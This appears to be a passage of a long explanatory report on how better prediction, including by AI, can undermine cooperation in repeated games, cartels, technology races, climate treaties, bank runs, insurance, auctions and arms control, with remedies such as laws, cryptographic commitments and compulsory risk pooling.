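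Investors in Shimao's model get their clues for free. If they had to pay for them, as in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, better public analysis would probably also give them less reason to look for clues.

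## Does cooperation last when the parties can foresee how it ends?

Selfish parties may stop cooperating once they both know exactly when their relationship will end, because they behave well now for the sake of future cooperation. This is bad for two business partners, but if the parties are a cartel, their customers benefit. Parties may also foresee other things, such as who will gain from an agreement, who is ahead in a race, or whether a bank will fail, and the effects vary.

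### Why an unknown end helps

Suppose Ann and Bob play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each gets more by defecting, whatever the other does.

Now suppose that after each round there is a probability δ that they will play another. Both cooperate until somebody defects, and after that both always defect. On average there are 1/(1 − δ) rounds left, counting the current one. A player who keeps cooperating expects 3/(1 − δ). One who defects gets 5 now and 1 in each later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

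3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. So cooperation can last if there is at least an even chance of another round. It doesn't have to, because always defecting is an equilibrium too.

If both players know that the tenth round is the last, they will defect in it, since nothing comes afterwards. Cooperating in the ninth round then can't change what happens in the tenth, so they defect in the ninth as well. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to the eighth round and every earlier one. Each player ends up with 10 instead of the 30 they would have got if both had always cooperated.

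The result is quite different if only one party can foresee the end. The table is based on a 90% chance of another round after each one, so the game lasts ten rounds on average.

| Who can foresee the last round | Ann's average total | Bob's average total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 30 | 30 |
| Only Ann, and Bob knows it | 32 | 27 |
| Both, and both know it | 10 | 10 |

In the second row, Ann cooperates until the last round and then defects. Bob knows this will happen, but he would lose more by ending the cooperation early. With these payoffs, he keeps cooperating as long as the chance of another round is at least about 64%. Giving both sides the same information undid the harm from one-sided prediction in the painting auction, but here it does far more harm than one-sided prediction.

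How early the forecast comes also matters. If both players learn of the end only when three rounds are left, they defect in those three rounds, but they have as much reason as before to cooperate until then. In a ten-round game, each would get 24.

### How much doubt is enough

The full backward induction argument needs the last round to be common knowledge, not just known to both players. In a ten-round game, Ann defects in the ninth round because she expects Bob to defect in the tenth. She defects in the eighth because she thinks he expects her to defect in the tenth and will therefore defect in the ninth. Each earlier round adds another layer of expectations.

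Neyman showed in *Cooperation in repeated games* (1999) that a tiny departure from common knowledge is enough to allow cooperation. In his model, the players very probably know the exact number of rounds, know that the other knows, and so on for many levels, and their error never exceeds a fixed number of rounds. Two partners who each privately received an excellent forecast of the end might therefore keep cooperating, even though a public announcement of the same date could stop them. Salmi similarly finds in *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (2024) that cooperation can survive when each player privately knows a deadline, even if the two deadlines are strongly correlated.

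*Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012) tested this kind of doubt in the laboratory. One player saw the true number of rounds and the other saw a number that was five too low, but neither knew which they had seen. A player who saw 20 couldn't tell whether the game would last 20 rounds or 25. If it was 25, her partner had seen 25 and thought it might last 30. Cooperating until the second-last round and always defecting are both equilibria of this game, and many players cooperated.

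David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson argued in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) that doubt about a partner's character can have the same effect. Suppose Bob either always defects or cooperates until somebody defects. Over ten rounds, Ann does better by cooperating until he defects than by always defecting if there is more than a 1 in 17 chance that he is the cooperative kind. Over four rounds, the chance has to be above 1 in 5. A selfish Bob then has reason to imitate the cooperative kind for most of the game, and both can gain from Ann's doubt. They would lose that gain if a predictor proved to each of them that the other was selfish.

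### What people do when they know the last round

People don't usually defect from the start, even when they know exactly when a game will end. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalyzes five earlier experiments and reports a new one in which students played 20 or 30 games, each with a randomly chosen partner. Games lasted four or eight rounds, and the payoffs made cooperation either easy or difficult.

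In the long, easy games, first-round cooperation rose to almost 90% as the students gained experience. But they also learned to defect before their partners did. Among pairs who got past the first round, the most common round for the first defection came about one round earlier for every ten games played. Play was therefore moving toward the backward-induction prediction, but very slowly.

An experiment by Embrey and colleagues suggests that long games don't encourage cooperation by having too many rounds for people to reason back through. They chose payoffs so that in both the long, difficult games and the short, easy ones, a player needed to be roughly 40% sure of a cooperative partner before cooperation was worth trying. First-round cooperation was similar in the two, mostly between 40% and 60%, although the long games had twice as many rounds.

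To see what would happen with more practice, Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student's choices and simulated 1,000 games. In the long, easy games, cooperation in the early rounds kept declining but had not disappeared by the end of the simulation. In the other three versions, cooperation soon fell below 10%. People rarely get that much practice with a known deadline, but an AI agent could play thousands of such games in training before facing a real partner.

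### Why a cartel can suffer from good forecasts

Firms that collude without a contract are in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because each can win its rivals' customers by undercutting them but risks starting a price war. In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) pointed out that this temptation is often greatest when demand is high. A firm that cheats in a boom captures an unusually large market, while the punishment comes later, when demand will probably be closer to normal. To stop its members from cheating, the cartel has to accept lower profits in booms, and it may have to cut its price.

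Suppose two firms with no production costs sell to customers who will each pay up to $10. Each season is equally likely to bring 150 customers or 50, and each firm values next season's profit at 55% of this season's. If the firms can't forecast demand, each expects to earn $500 a season by charging $10 and sharing the market. Undercutting slightly would bring in an extra $500 now but lose $500 in every later season, a total loss worth about $611 today, so neither firm undercuts.

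With a perfect forecast, a firm can wait for a busy season and gain $750 by cheating. The firms can then charge at most about $5.24 in busy seasons without tempting each other to cheat. Their average joint profit falls from $1,000 to about $643 a season, and their customers save the difference. The firms could have kept their original prices if the forecast were right no more than 72% of the time, or, even with a perfect forecast, if they valued next season's profit at 60% or more of this season's.

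Miklós-Thal and Tucker (2019), in *Collusion by Algorithm*, similarly concluded that AI that predicts demand can make firms in a cartel more tempted to cheat. Their later article, *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2024), explains that better forecasts also help a cartel tailor its prices, charging more when it expects high demand and less when it expects low demand. This tailoring can help or hurt customers, depending on what the firms would charge without a forecast, while the extra temptation to cheat helps customers.

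In other models, better forecasts can help the cartel. O'Connor and Wilson (2019), in *Reduced Demand Uncertainty and the Sustainability of Collusion*, find that they may also make collusion possible where it wasn't before. In Martin and Rasch (2022), where firms can cut prices secretly, the cartel's profits first fall and then rise as prediction improves. A firm whose sales drop usually can't tell whether demand is weak or a rival is cheating, but with a near-perfect forecast it can.

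Evidence from real industries is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner argued that railroads in the 1880s and the cement industry fit their theory. Domowitz, Hubbard and Petersen, in *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions. But in industries with high profit margins, prices moved against the business cycle more than elsewhere, as the theory predicts.

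A cartel can also avoid the temptation by having a third party make the forecast and withhold part of it from the firms. In the example, an algorithm that correctly predicted demand but gave the firms only a recommended price of $10 would restore the full cartel price. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, work out what information such an algorithm should disclose to maximize the firms' profits. In their main model, it reveals the level of demand when demand is below some cutoff, and otherwise reveals only that demand is above the cutoff. Customers pay higher prices than they would if the firms saw the full forecast, and under an additional condition, a more accurate algorithm makes customers worse off.

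Sugaya and Wolitzky's motivating example is RealPage, a company that recommends rents to competing landlords using data it collects from them. The US Department of Justice and eight states sued it in August 2024. Sugaya and Wolitzky caution that a company like RealPage may not aim to maximize its clients' joint profit. The scheme in their model also works only if firms can't forecast booms themselves, which will be harder to ensure as forecasting gets easier.

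Some pricing algorithms follow rivals' prices without forecasting anything. In a small experiment that Miklós-Thal and Tucker describe, business students spent two weeks setting prices in markets with three sellers. Prices were closer to the monopoly level where students could use rules such as "match the lowest price" than where they had to set every price by hand. A rule like this makes undercutting pointless, because rivals match the lower price at once.

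### Should rivals in a technology race know who is ahead?

In a race to develop a dangerous technology, rivals can get ahead by neglecting safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race between teams building AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

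The table applies their formulas to two teams.

| | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If both know both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability matters more, high enmity (μ = 2, e = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Capability matters less, lower enmity (μ = 0.5, e = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first row, teams that know nothing take full precautions, because cutting them would add too little to their chance of winning to justify the risk. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but then it usually loses. When both capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and the follower drops all its precautions, the leader can stay ahead only by cutting its own safety level to 0.3, which makes the chance of disaster 70%. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader can take full precautions.

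Armstrong and colleagues conclude that it is safest for teams to know no one's capability, including their own. The second row shows that knowing everyone's capability can be better or worse than knowing only their own, depending on the situation.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, object that in this model the team with the highest score always wins, whereas research involves luck. In their version, a higher score only improves a state's chance of winning. Learning each other's capabilities again makes close rivals more reckless, but it also leads rivals with very different capabilities to take fewer risks. They find that the second effect is larger, which makes public information safer than private information, unless small leads are very likely to decide the race.

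The atomic bomb is a historical example of the second effect. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. An accurate forecast of Germany's progress might have removed one of the main reasons for hurrying. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to matter most when a new technology refines an existing one, and least when researchers still have to search widely for an idea that works. A forecast that would help early in a race could therefore be dangerous later on.

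### Agreements before anyone knows who will gain

Like people who insure each other, countries may sign an agreement only because they don't yet know who will gain from it. Suppose two countries can build a joint flood defence that costs each of them 40. It will be worth 100 to one country and 20 to the other, and each is equally likely to be the one that benefits more. Each expects to gain 60 − 40 = 20, so both sign. If a climate model shows beforehand which country will benefit less, that country expects to lose 20 and refuses, and the two miss a combined gain of 40. The other country could save the deal by paying it at least 20, so the forecast prevents the deal only if such payments are impractical.

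In *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (1998), Sang-Lyul Na and Hyun Song Shin showed that countries can do better by negotiating climate treaties before they learn how costs and benefits will fall on each of them, because until then they all have similar interests.

But uncertainty can also prevent an agreement. Suppose ten countries will each lose 30 in a climate disaster unless their combined spending on prevention reaches some threshold. If they know the threshold is 150 and the other nine spend 15 each, the tenth should spend 15 too, because that saves it 30. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. If a country spends 15, it lowers the risk of disaster by at most 15 percentage points, which is worth only 4.5 to that country. Every country therefore prefers to spend nothing, although all would gain if each spent 20 and removed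 the risk.

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested games of this kind in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). Groups that knew the threshold usually avoided the disaster, while groups that didn't almost always failed. Uncertainty about the disaster's severity made little difference. In their 2014 experiment, behaviour changed sharply once uncertainty about the threshold was small enough. In the example, that happens when forecasters narrow the range to a width of less than 30, such as 140 to 160. Each country then has reason to pay its share if the others do.

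So an AI that located the threshold could make a treaty possible, but a good climate model might well also identify the winners and losers, which could make a treaty impossible.

### Sharper signals and sudden runs

A bank run is also a failure of cooperation, since all the depositors may be better off if everyone stays. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, use a standard model of runs to study what AI would change. In the model, a crisis occurs if the share of investors who run is at least θ, the financial system's resilience. Running pays 0. Staying costs c, and it earns b if there is no crisis.

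Each investor estimates θ with some error and runs if their estimate is too low. An investor who is indifferent between running and staying considers every share of others running, from 0 to 1, equally likely. If the crisis threshold is θ\*, staying therefore succeeds with probability θ\*, so bθ\* must equal c. The threshold is then c/b, whatever the size of the errors.

If c is 4 and b is 10, a crisis occurs whenever resilience is below 0.40. The table shows the share of investors who run when each investor's error is uniformly distributed between -0.1 and 0.1, and when it is uniformly distributed between -0.01 and 0.01.

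| Resilience | Share who run with large errors | Share who run with small errors | Crisis? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45 | 15% | 0% | No |
| 0.41 | 35% | 0% | No |
| 0.39 | 45% | 90% | Yes |
| 0.35 | 65% | 100% | Yes |

Better private information doesn't make crises more likely in this model, and it prevents some needless withdrawals when the system is healthy. But it also removes the gradual rise in withdrawals that a central bank might have taken as a warning. A slight fall in resilience, from 0.41 to 0.39, moves the system from complete calm to a nearly complete run.

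Danielsson and Uthemann see two further dangers in AI. If AI systems all rely on the same data, their shared signal can coordinate them, so that either calm or a run becomes self-fulfilling. AI can also sell faster than humans. In one example, human investors who try to run have a 50% chance of getting out in time, while AI investors always do. The crisis threshold is then 0.20 if all the investors are human, 0.30 if half are AI, and 0.40 if all are AI, so the system fails at levels of resilience that would be safe with only human investors. Neither danger comes from more accurate private forecasts. Both are results from a model, and Danielsson and Uthemann don't test them on data from actual crises.

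### When failure is permanent

Accurate news can be especially harmful if people react to it in a way that nobody can undo. Suppose a bank's creditors think there is an 80% chance that it is sound, and will withdraw their money if their estimate falls below 60%. Without news, they leave their money in. An accurate report has a 20% chance of showing that the bank is unsound, in which case their withdrawals will close it for good. A vaguer report that never pushed their estimate below 60% would keep the bank open.

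Kirk (2026), in *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information*, studies parties who jointly choose how clear their shared information will be. Kirk concludes that they will choose at least some opacity if two conditions hold. First, with the clearest information, every equilibrium carries a risk of permanent collapse that doesn't shrink to zero as the remaining noise vanishes. Second, some vaguer information would allow an equilibrium in which that risk does shrink to zero. The conclusion follows almost directly from these conditions, so its practical importance depends largely on how often real institutions meet them.

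In the bank example, an accurate report can be better than a vague one in two cases. If the creditors start out only 50% confident that the bank is sound, they withdraw unless they get good news, so an accurate report gives the bank an even chance of survival instead of none. If an unsound bank is going to fail anyway, a vague report only delays the failure while more people deposit money they will lose.

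Kirk also assumes that no party can privately get a clearer signal than the others. Accounting rules or a statistics agency might ensure this where information is hard to collect. But a creditor with a superhuman predictor could work out what the report left vague and withdraw before anyone else.

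## What could preserve the useful ignorance or take its place?

Laws, encryption and random noise can keep some facts from being used, but they protect much less against a predictor that infers the same facts from other evidence. Arrangements that work even when everybody knows the facts usually hold up better against prediction, but they are harder to set up because people often have to accept them before they know who will gain.

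### Laws that keep genetic results from insurers

Governments restrict insurers' use of genetic tests in different ways. Dixon, Horton and colleagues (2024), in *Genomics and insurance in the United Kingdom*, compare the American and Canadian laws with the British code, a voluntary agreement between the government and the Association of British Insurers. The UK government's March 2026 review, *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance*, gives the code's current terms.

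| Rule | What it restricts | What insurers can still use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) | Genetic information in health insurance | Genetic information in life insurance, unless state law forbids it |
| Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act | Making customers take a test or disclose a result, for any kind of insurance | Family history, and results that customers agree in writing to share |
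| UK code | Requiring any genetic test, and using most results that predict future disease | Family history, tests that diagnose existing symptoms, and Huntington's results for life cover above £500,000 |

The British exception for Huntington's disease affects few people, because 93% of new life policies in 2024 were below the £500,000 limit. No insurer has applied in over 20 years to add another condition.

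The code also lets insurers take account of favourable test results, so someone with a family history of a disease may pay less if she volunteers a result showing that she didn't inherit the risk. This can start the kind of unravelling that exposed the weak defender. Suppose 100 applicants each have a parent with Huntington's, which gives each a 50% chance of carrying the variant. If half of them take the test and the 25 with good results disclose them, 50 of the remaining 75 carry the variant. An insurer that prices by family history then has reason to treat those 75 as having a 67% risk. If all 100 take the test and the 50 with good results disclose them, the insurer can infer that the other 50 are carriers without seeing their results.

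AI may also weaken laws that restrict insurers' use of genetic tests. The UK government notes that AI can make highly accurate health predictions from existing data without any genetic test. To stop insurers from using such predictions, a law would have to restrict what they infer as well as which tests they see. That would be difficult to enforce, because regulators can't tell from a premium how the insurer calculated it.

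### Why banning insurers isn't enough

A ban that applies only to insurers still lets customers learn their own risk and buy cover accordingly, which causes adverse selection. Azevedo and colleagues conclude that such a ban is sometimes "Pareto dominated", meaning that another policy would make some people better off and nobody worse off.

Keeping customers ignorant as well would often be worse, since a warning can lead to treatment. Banning insurers from using test results at least makes people less afraid to take tests. The UK government has heard that some people delay tests because they worry about insurance, but its evidence is anecdotal and it plans to gather more.

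British insurers remain largely content with the code, but this is only weak evidence that it would survive better prediction, because few people have predictive results yet. Applicants reported 2,700 such results to insurers in 2024. Dixon and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many others had results and did not report them.

The EU's AI Act classes AI used to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance as "high-risk", whatever data it uses. This brings duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. In examples from the European Commission, a system that estimates a life insurance applicant's chance of dying is high-risk, while systems that handle claims or help design new products are not.

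The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They won't apply to systems already on the market by then unless their design later changes significantly, so insurers have a reason to launch early. *Article 27* of the Act will also require insurers to assess how such a system affects people's fundamental rights before they use it. Insurance Europe, the insurers' trade body, wants this requirement dropped. Its *Digital omnibus supporting innovation and consumer protection in the insurance sector* argues that the assessment overlaps with one that data protection law already requires.

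None of this forbids accurate prediction. The Act might prevent some mistaken or discriminatory prices, but a correct forecast of illness could still put a person in a costlier risk class.

### Sealing a bid with mathematics

In a commit-reveal auction, each bidder first publishes a scrambled version of her bid, called a commitment. After the deadline she reveals the bid and the random number she used to scramble it, and anyone can check that they match the commitment. A corrupt official like those in the Russian auctions would have no bids to leak before the deadline.

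This rule is easy for the seller to adopt and takes very little computing power. Its main practical weakness is that a bidder may refuse to reveal her bid after seeing the others. The seller can discourage this by requiring a deposit, which the bidder loses if she doesn't reveal her bid.

Bidders usually scramble a bid with a hash function, a formula that is easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse. There may be only a few thousand plausible bids, so without the random number the official could scramble each one and see which result matched. Adding the random number prevents this, but the bid stays secret only if nobody has a fast way to reverse the formula, and someone might find one.

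Some other kinds of secrecy hold up against any amount of computing power. Suppose Ann's bid is 430. She picks a random number from 0 to 999, say 712, and sends it to one server. She sends 718 to another, because 712 + 718 = 1,430, which ends in her bid. Each server's number fits every possible bid equally well, so even a computer with unlimited power couldn't work out the bid from just one of the numbers. This protection fails if the servers' operators compare numbers, so bidders have to trust at least one of them.

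Danish sugar beet farmers used a more elaborate version in 2008, which Peter Bogetoft and colleagues described in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live* (2009). About 1,200 farmers traded production rights in an auction run on three servers. They didn't want Danisco, the only company that bought their beets, to learn from their bids how profitable their farms were. Danisco, the farmers' association and a group of researchers each ran one server.

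A commitment that a bidder makes on her own can't both hide her bid perfectly and make it impossible for her to change it. If the commitment reveals nothing about her bid, it must fit every possible bid. With enough computing power, she could then replace the random number she used to make the commitment with one that fits a different bid, and change her bid after the deadline. Designers therefore have to choose whether to rely on limits to computing power to keep the bid secret or to stop the bidder from changing it.

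That choice matters because a method that seems safe today may not stay safe. A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key cryptography that has long protected most internet traffic. In August 2024, the US standards agency, NIST, published its first three standards designed to resist such computers. Two of them rely on lattice problems, mathematical problems that nobody has proved to be hard, so a better mathematician, human or AI, might find a fast way to solve them.

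A rival can also record an encrypted bid now and decrypt it years later. The contract will have been awarded by then, but the bid may still reveal the firm's costs. No encryption stops a rival from predicting a bid from the firm's past bids and the price of its materials.

### Adding noise to offers

Haggling has the same problem, because a buyer's offers can reveal her budget even if she encrypts it. Rani therefore tested a policy that adds a random amount to each offer. The noise is largest in early rounds and shrinks as a deal approaches, and no offer may exceed the budget.

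In 3,000 simulated negotiations, the policy reduced the accuracy of the three models that Rani had trained to infer budgets by 43 to 50 percentage points, to 32.5–40.2%. A buyer can adopt it without anyone else's consent, but it lowered the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 97.0% to 90.4%, and reaching a deal took about 43% longer.

Buyers also paid more, with the average price rising from 89.0% to 90.8% of the buyer's budget. Rani treats this as a small gain because the paper's measure of success is the ratio of price to budget, but a buyer with $3,000 to spend would pay $2,724 instead of $2,670.

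The models had learned from offers without noise, which made the test easier for the buyer. A model that could adapt to the noise did only slightly better, at 34.1% instead of 32.5%. But all the models only watched, whereas a real seller could make offers designed to draw out information. A seller who met the same buyer repeatedly could also average out much of the noise. Over 100 negotiations with the same budget, this would cut the random error to about a tenth, and the highest offer would probably be close to the budget. Rani's mathematical guarantee of privacy doesn't cover the policy as tested, because it assumes that offers are capped by a public limit, not by the buyer's own budget.

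### Making everyone share the risk

Compulsory insurance at a single price works even if everyone's risk is public. In the example with five groups of customers, the insurer could charge them all $3,000, and the death spiral would never start because nobody could leave. In the two-person example, each would keep 62.5 no matter how accurate the forecast was.

A legislature has to impose such a scheme, and some people are worse off under it once they know their risk. People in the safest of the five groups would pay $3,000 for cover they value at $1,100. But before anyone knew which group they were in, everyone who dislikes risk would have wanted the scheme.

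Better prediction could weaken political support for a single insurance price. On Azevedo and colleagues' high estimate for future genetic scores for prostate cancer, almost 80% of men in the standard insurance class would have a below-average risk, because a minority would carry most of the risk. If men knew their scores and voted only to lower their own premiums, a large majority would vote against a single price. An existing single-price scheme might survive, since voters also care about their relatives and fairness, but a new one would be harder to pass.

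If private insurers provide the cover, they still have a reason to predict who will fall ill. In the example, every customer brings in $3,000, but one from the safest group costs $1,000 on average and one from the riskiest costs $5,000. Insurers might then advertise only where healthy people will see the ads, or give sick customers poor service. Governments can counter this by transferring money between insurers. An insurer would pay $2,000 into a common fund for each customer from the safest group and receive $2,000 for each customer from the riskiest. Whoever runs the fund must predict costs about as well as the insurers do, so a public predictor would help preserve the pool.

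A single price also gives people less reason to reduce their own risk. This matters little for inherited disease but a lot for houses in fire-prone valleys.

### Contracts signed before the forecast

People can share a risk voluntarily if they sign a long enough contract before anyone has the forecast. Britain already has many such contracts. According to the UK government, insurers can't change the terms of most life, critical illness and income protection policies after the sale, and some last 50 years or more.

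The difficulty is that customers can usually leave. Suppose nobody knows their health this year, but next year half of the customers will cost $100 to insure and half will cost $300. An insurer that promised everybody a price of $200 next year would lose the healthy half to a rival charging $100. It can avoid this by collecting some of the money in advance. Ignoring interest, these contracts all break even:

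| Extra payment this year | Next year's price if healthy | Next year's price if ill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $100 | $300 |
| $50 | $100 | $200 |
| $100 | $100 | $100 |

*The Role of Commitment in Dynamic Contracts* (2003), by Igal Hendel and Alessandro Lizzeri, reports this pattern in American life insurance. Almost all the contracts they studied required customers to pay some money early. Contracts with larger early payments cost less in total for the same period of cover, allowing for interest. This fits the theory, since healthy customers who have already paid have less reason to leave, which keeps the insurer's pool healthier. Early payments are hardest on people who are short of money when they sign, often because they are young, and who may buy too little protection or none.

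*Time-Consistent Health Insurance* (John Cochrane, 1995) proposes a way to let customers change health insurers without losing their protection. Suppose an illness raises a woman's fair premium from $5,000 to $15,000 a year for 20 years. Her insurer pays the difference, $200,000 before interest, into an account that she can use only for premiums. She can then afford cover from any insurer, so her own has no reason to treat her badly. If one customer in 100 has such an illness each year, this protection adds about $2,000 to everyone's annual premium. If her health improves and her fair premium falls, the insurer takes money back from her account.

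This works only if the customer and the insurer accept the same estimate of her future costs. A predictor they both trusted would help them agree on the payment, but if only the insurer could see the forecast, it could underpay her. The insurer could also go bankrupt if a new forecast raised the expected costs of many customers at once.

Signing a contract before the forecast is hardest when the forecast can come early in life, as a genetic one can. People can still insure against a bad test result if nobody has done the test yet, and in 1994 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed "genetic insurance" for this purpose. But someone who had secretly taken a cheap home test would know whether to buy it, so the seller would face adverse selection again unless everyone had to buy.

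### Auctions in which foresight doesn't pay

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. William Vickrey showed in 1961 that a bidder who knows what the object is worth to her can't do better than to bid that amount, because her bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays.

Under this rule, Bob gains nothing by foreseeing Ann's bid. If her bid is below his value, he would win and pay her bid anyway. If it is above his value, he could win only by paying more than the painting is worth to him. The painting always goes to the person who values it more, and the seller still earns 1/3 on average, as in the ordinary first-price auction. The seller can introduce the rule without the bidders' agreement.

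But a second-price auction leaves the seller open to collusion. Suppose the painting is worth 0.8 to Ann and 0.6 to Bob, and they agree to let her win. She bids 0.8, he bids nothing, and she gets the painting for free. Bob can't gain by breaking the deal, because he would have to pay 0.8 to win. In a first-price auction, Ann would have to bid very little to benefit from the deal, and Bob could then gain by breaking it and bidding slightly more.

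Bidders also have to trust the auctioneer. If Ann bids 0.8 and Bob bids 0.6, a dishonest auctioneer can invent a bid of 0.79 and raise her price from 0.6 to match it. Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li, in *Credible Auctions* (2020), showed that if a sealed-bid auction is designed to earn the seller as much as possible and bidders can safely bid their true values, the auctioneer can profit from cheating in ways they can't detect. An open auction with rising bids avoids this, because Ann can stop bidding as soon as Bob drops out, but it may help bidders collude, since they can watch each other.

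Foresight can still do harm in a second-price auction. If Bob dislikes Ann and knows she will bid 0.8, he can safely bid 0.79 just to make her pay more. A seller who can predict Ann's value can do the same without a fake bid, by openly refusing to sell for less than 0.79.

The rule also protects the seller less when bidders are unsure what the object is worth. In the drilling-rights example, suppose only Bob knows the value of the rights, and he bids that amount. Ann can win only by bidding more, and she then pays exactly what the rights are worth, so she can't gain by taking part. If she bids nothing, Bob gets the rights for free, whereas the seller earned an average of 1/3 in the first-price version.

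### Mediators who know both limits

A mediator who knows a buyer's value and a seller's cost can propose a price that suits both without telling either the other's figure. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to mediators who have to rely on what the parties tell them. A mediator with a good enough predictor wouldn't need to ask, so in principle every worthwhile sale could take place.

Erdogan and colleagues tried this in 30 of their resource trades. They instructed a third copy of the same AI model to maximize the two traders' total gain, and each trader could privately accept or reject its proposal. The total gain was close to the maximum when the mediator knew both sides' exact values. When the traders knew those values and negotiated directly, all four models tested did worse than with vaguer information. But a mediator with little information did worse than direct talks, in which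 the traders could learn from each other's offers. The mediator also had a different goal from the traders, so the better result didn't come only from who had the information.

A mediator who keeps each side's information confidential can still reveal it through the price they propose. Suppose a mediator always proposes the midpoint between the seller's cost and the buyer's value. A seller with a cost of $40 who hears a proposal of $50 can work out that the buyer's value is $60. If he can keep bargaining, he can reject the proposal and demand $59. Both sides therefore must agree beforehand to trade at the mediator's price or not at all, and they need some way to enforce this. Choosing the price partly at random would reveal less but would divide the gains from trade less evenly.

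Both parties also have to trust whoever controls the mediator. A platform that earns a percentage of each sale might prefer high prices. And if the mediator infers values from past behaviour, a patient buyer could behave for months as if she valued things less than she does.

### Promises that depend on the other side's promise

Conditional commitments can make cooperation possible even when everyone knows the relationship is about to end. Suppose Ann and Bob must each submit a computer program to play the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each program can read the other's code. Ann submits one that cooperates if Bob's program is identical and otherwise defects. If Bob submits the same program, each gets 3. If he submits anything else, hers defects and he gets at most 1. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to submit this program, even though there is no future cooperation to protect.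 Moshe Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium in 2004.

Both sides have to be sure that the program they read is the one that will run. Two companies might arrange this by running their AI agents on a computer that neither controls. Governments would find it much harder, because they can't show each other every way a leader might overrule a program. Requiring identical programs is also fragile, since a single stray character would make both defect. Later designs cooperate with any program they can prove will cooperate with them, even if its code differs from theirs.

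Bargaining is harder because the parties disagree about which deal to make. Suppose Ann and Bob can divide $100, but get nothing if their demands add up to more than that. Bob could write a program that demands $60 but settles for $40 if the demands clash. This fallback avoids a failed deal, but it gives Ann a reason to write a program that demands $60 from any program that has one. Bob may foresee this and leave the fallback out. If Ann also demands $60 without a fallback, both get nothing, even though each program could read the other perfectly.

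Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way to limit the damage in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). The parties agree to replace the worst outcomes with ones that are better for both, while their agents choose as they would have anyway. They don't have to agree on how to divide the gains. In the dispute over territory worth 100, war gave A an average of 50 and B 30. The two states could agree that if their demands clash, they will hold a lottery for the whole territory instead of fighting, with a 60% chance of A winning and a 40% chance of B winning. A would then get an average of 60 and B 40.

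This works only if both sides bargain as if a clash still meant war. Otherwise, the milder penalty would encourage each to demand more, and clashes would become more common. It also requires the loser to hand over the territory, even though it might prefer to fight.

### Arms control without a list of targets

Rivals could agree to limit the weapons and sensors that threaten each other's hidden forces. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did something similar for missile defence by limiting interceptors, which helped ensure that each side's surviving missiles could get through. Such agreements can end easily, as this one did when the United States gave six months' notice and left in 2002. Limits on AI would also be harder to check than limits on interceptors. A ban on following missile submarines with drones might be verifiable, but inspectors can't see whether a country is using AI to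 search its old satellite images for launchers.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identified a more general problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Inspectors must see enough to show that a state is keeping its promises, but not so much that they help its rival attack. They found that this trade-off undermined arms control in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and during the Cold War. The arms races in those cases account for almost 40% of all arming worldwide in the past two centuries.

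Better prediction could make the conflict worse. The position of a missile truck soon goes out of date, but an AI trained on many past positions might learn which roads and tunnels the crews prefer. Better analysis of satellite images could also replace some inspections, but a system that could count every launcher would be close to being able to target them.

Commit-reveal methods could help here too. Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten developed such a scheme in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019). A state could publish a daily commitment to the position of each permitted launcher. When a rival's satellite photographed a launcher, the state would have to open the commitment for that place and time, which would show that it had declared the launcher without revealing anything about the others. Suppose the state has declared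 100 launchers and is hiding 10 more. If each photograph is equally likely to show any of the 110, 20 photographs have about an 85% chance of showing at least one hidden launcher.

Both governments would have to accept the scheme and protect it for years. If its secrecy relied on a problem being hard to compute and an AI solved that problem, the rival would have a complete list of targets. A safer design would make the secrecy unbreakable regardless of computing power, and rely on a hard problem only to stop the state from changing its declarations. A breakthrough could then let the state cheat, but it wouldn't expose the launchers.

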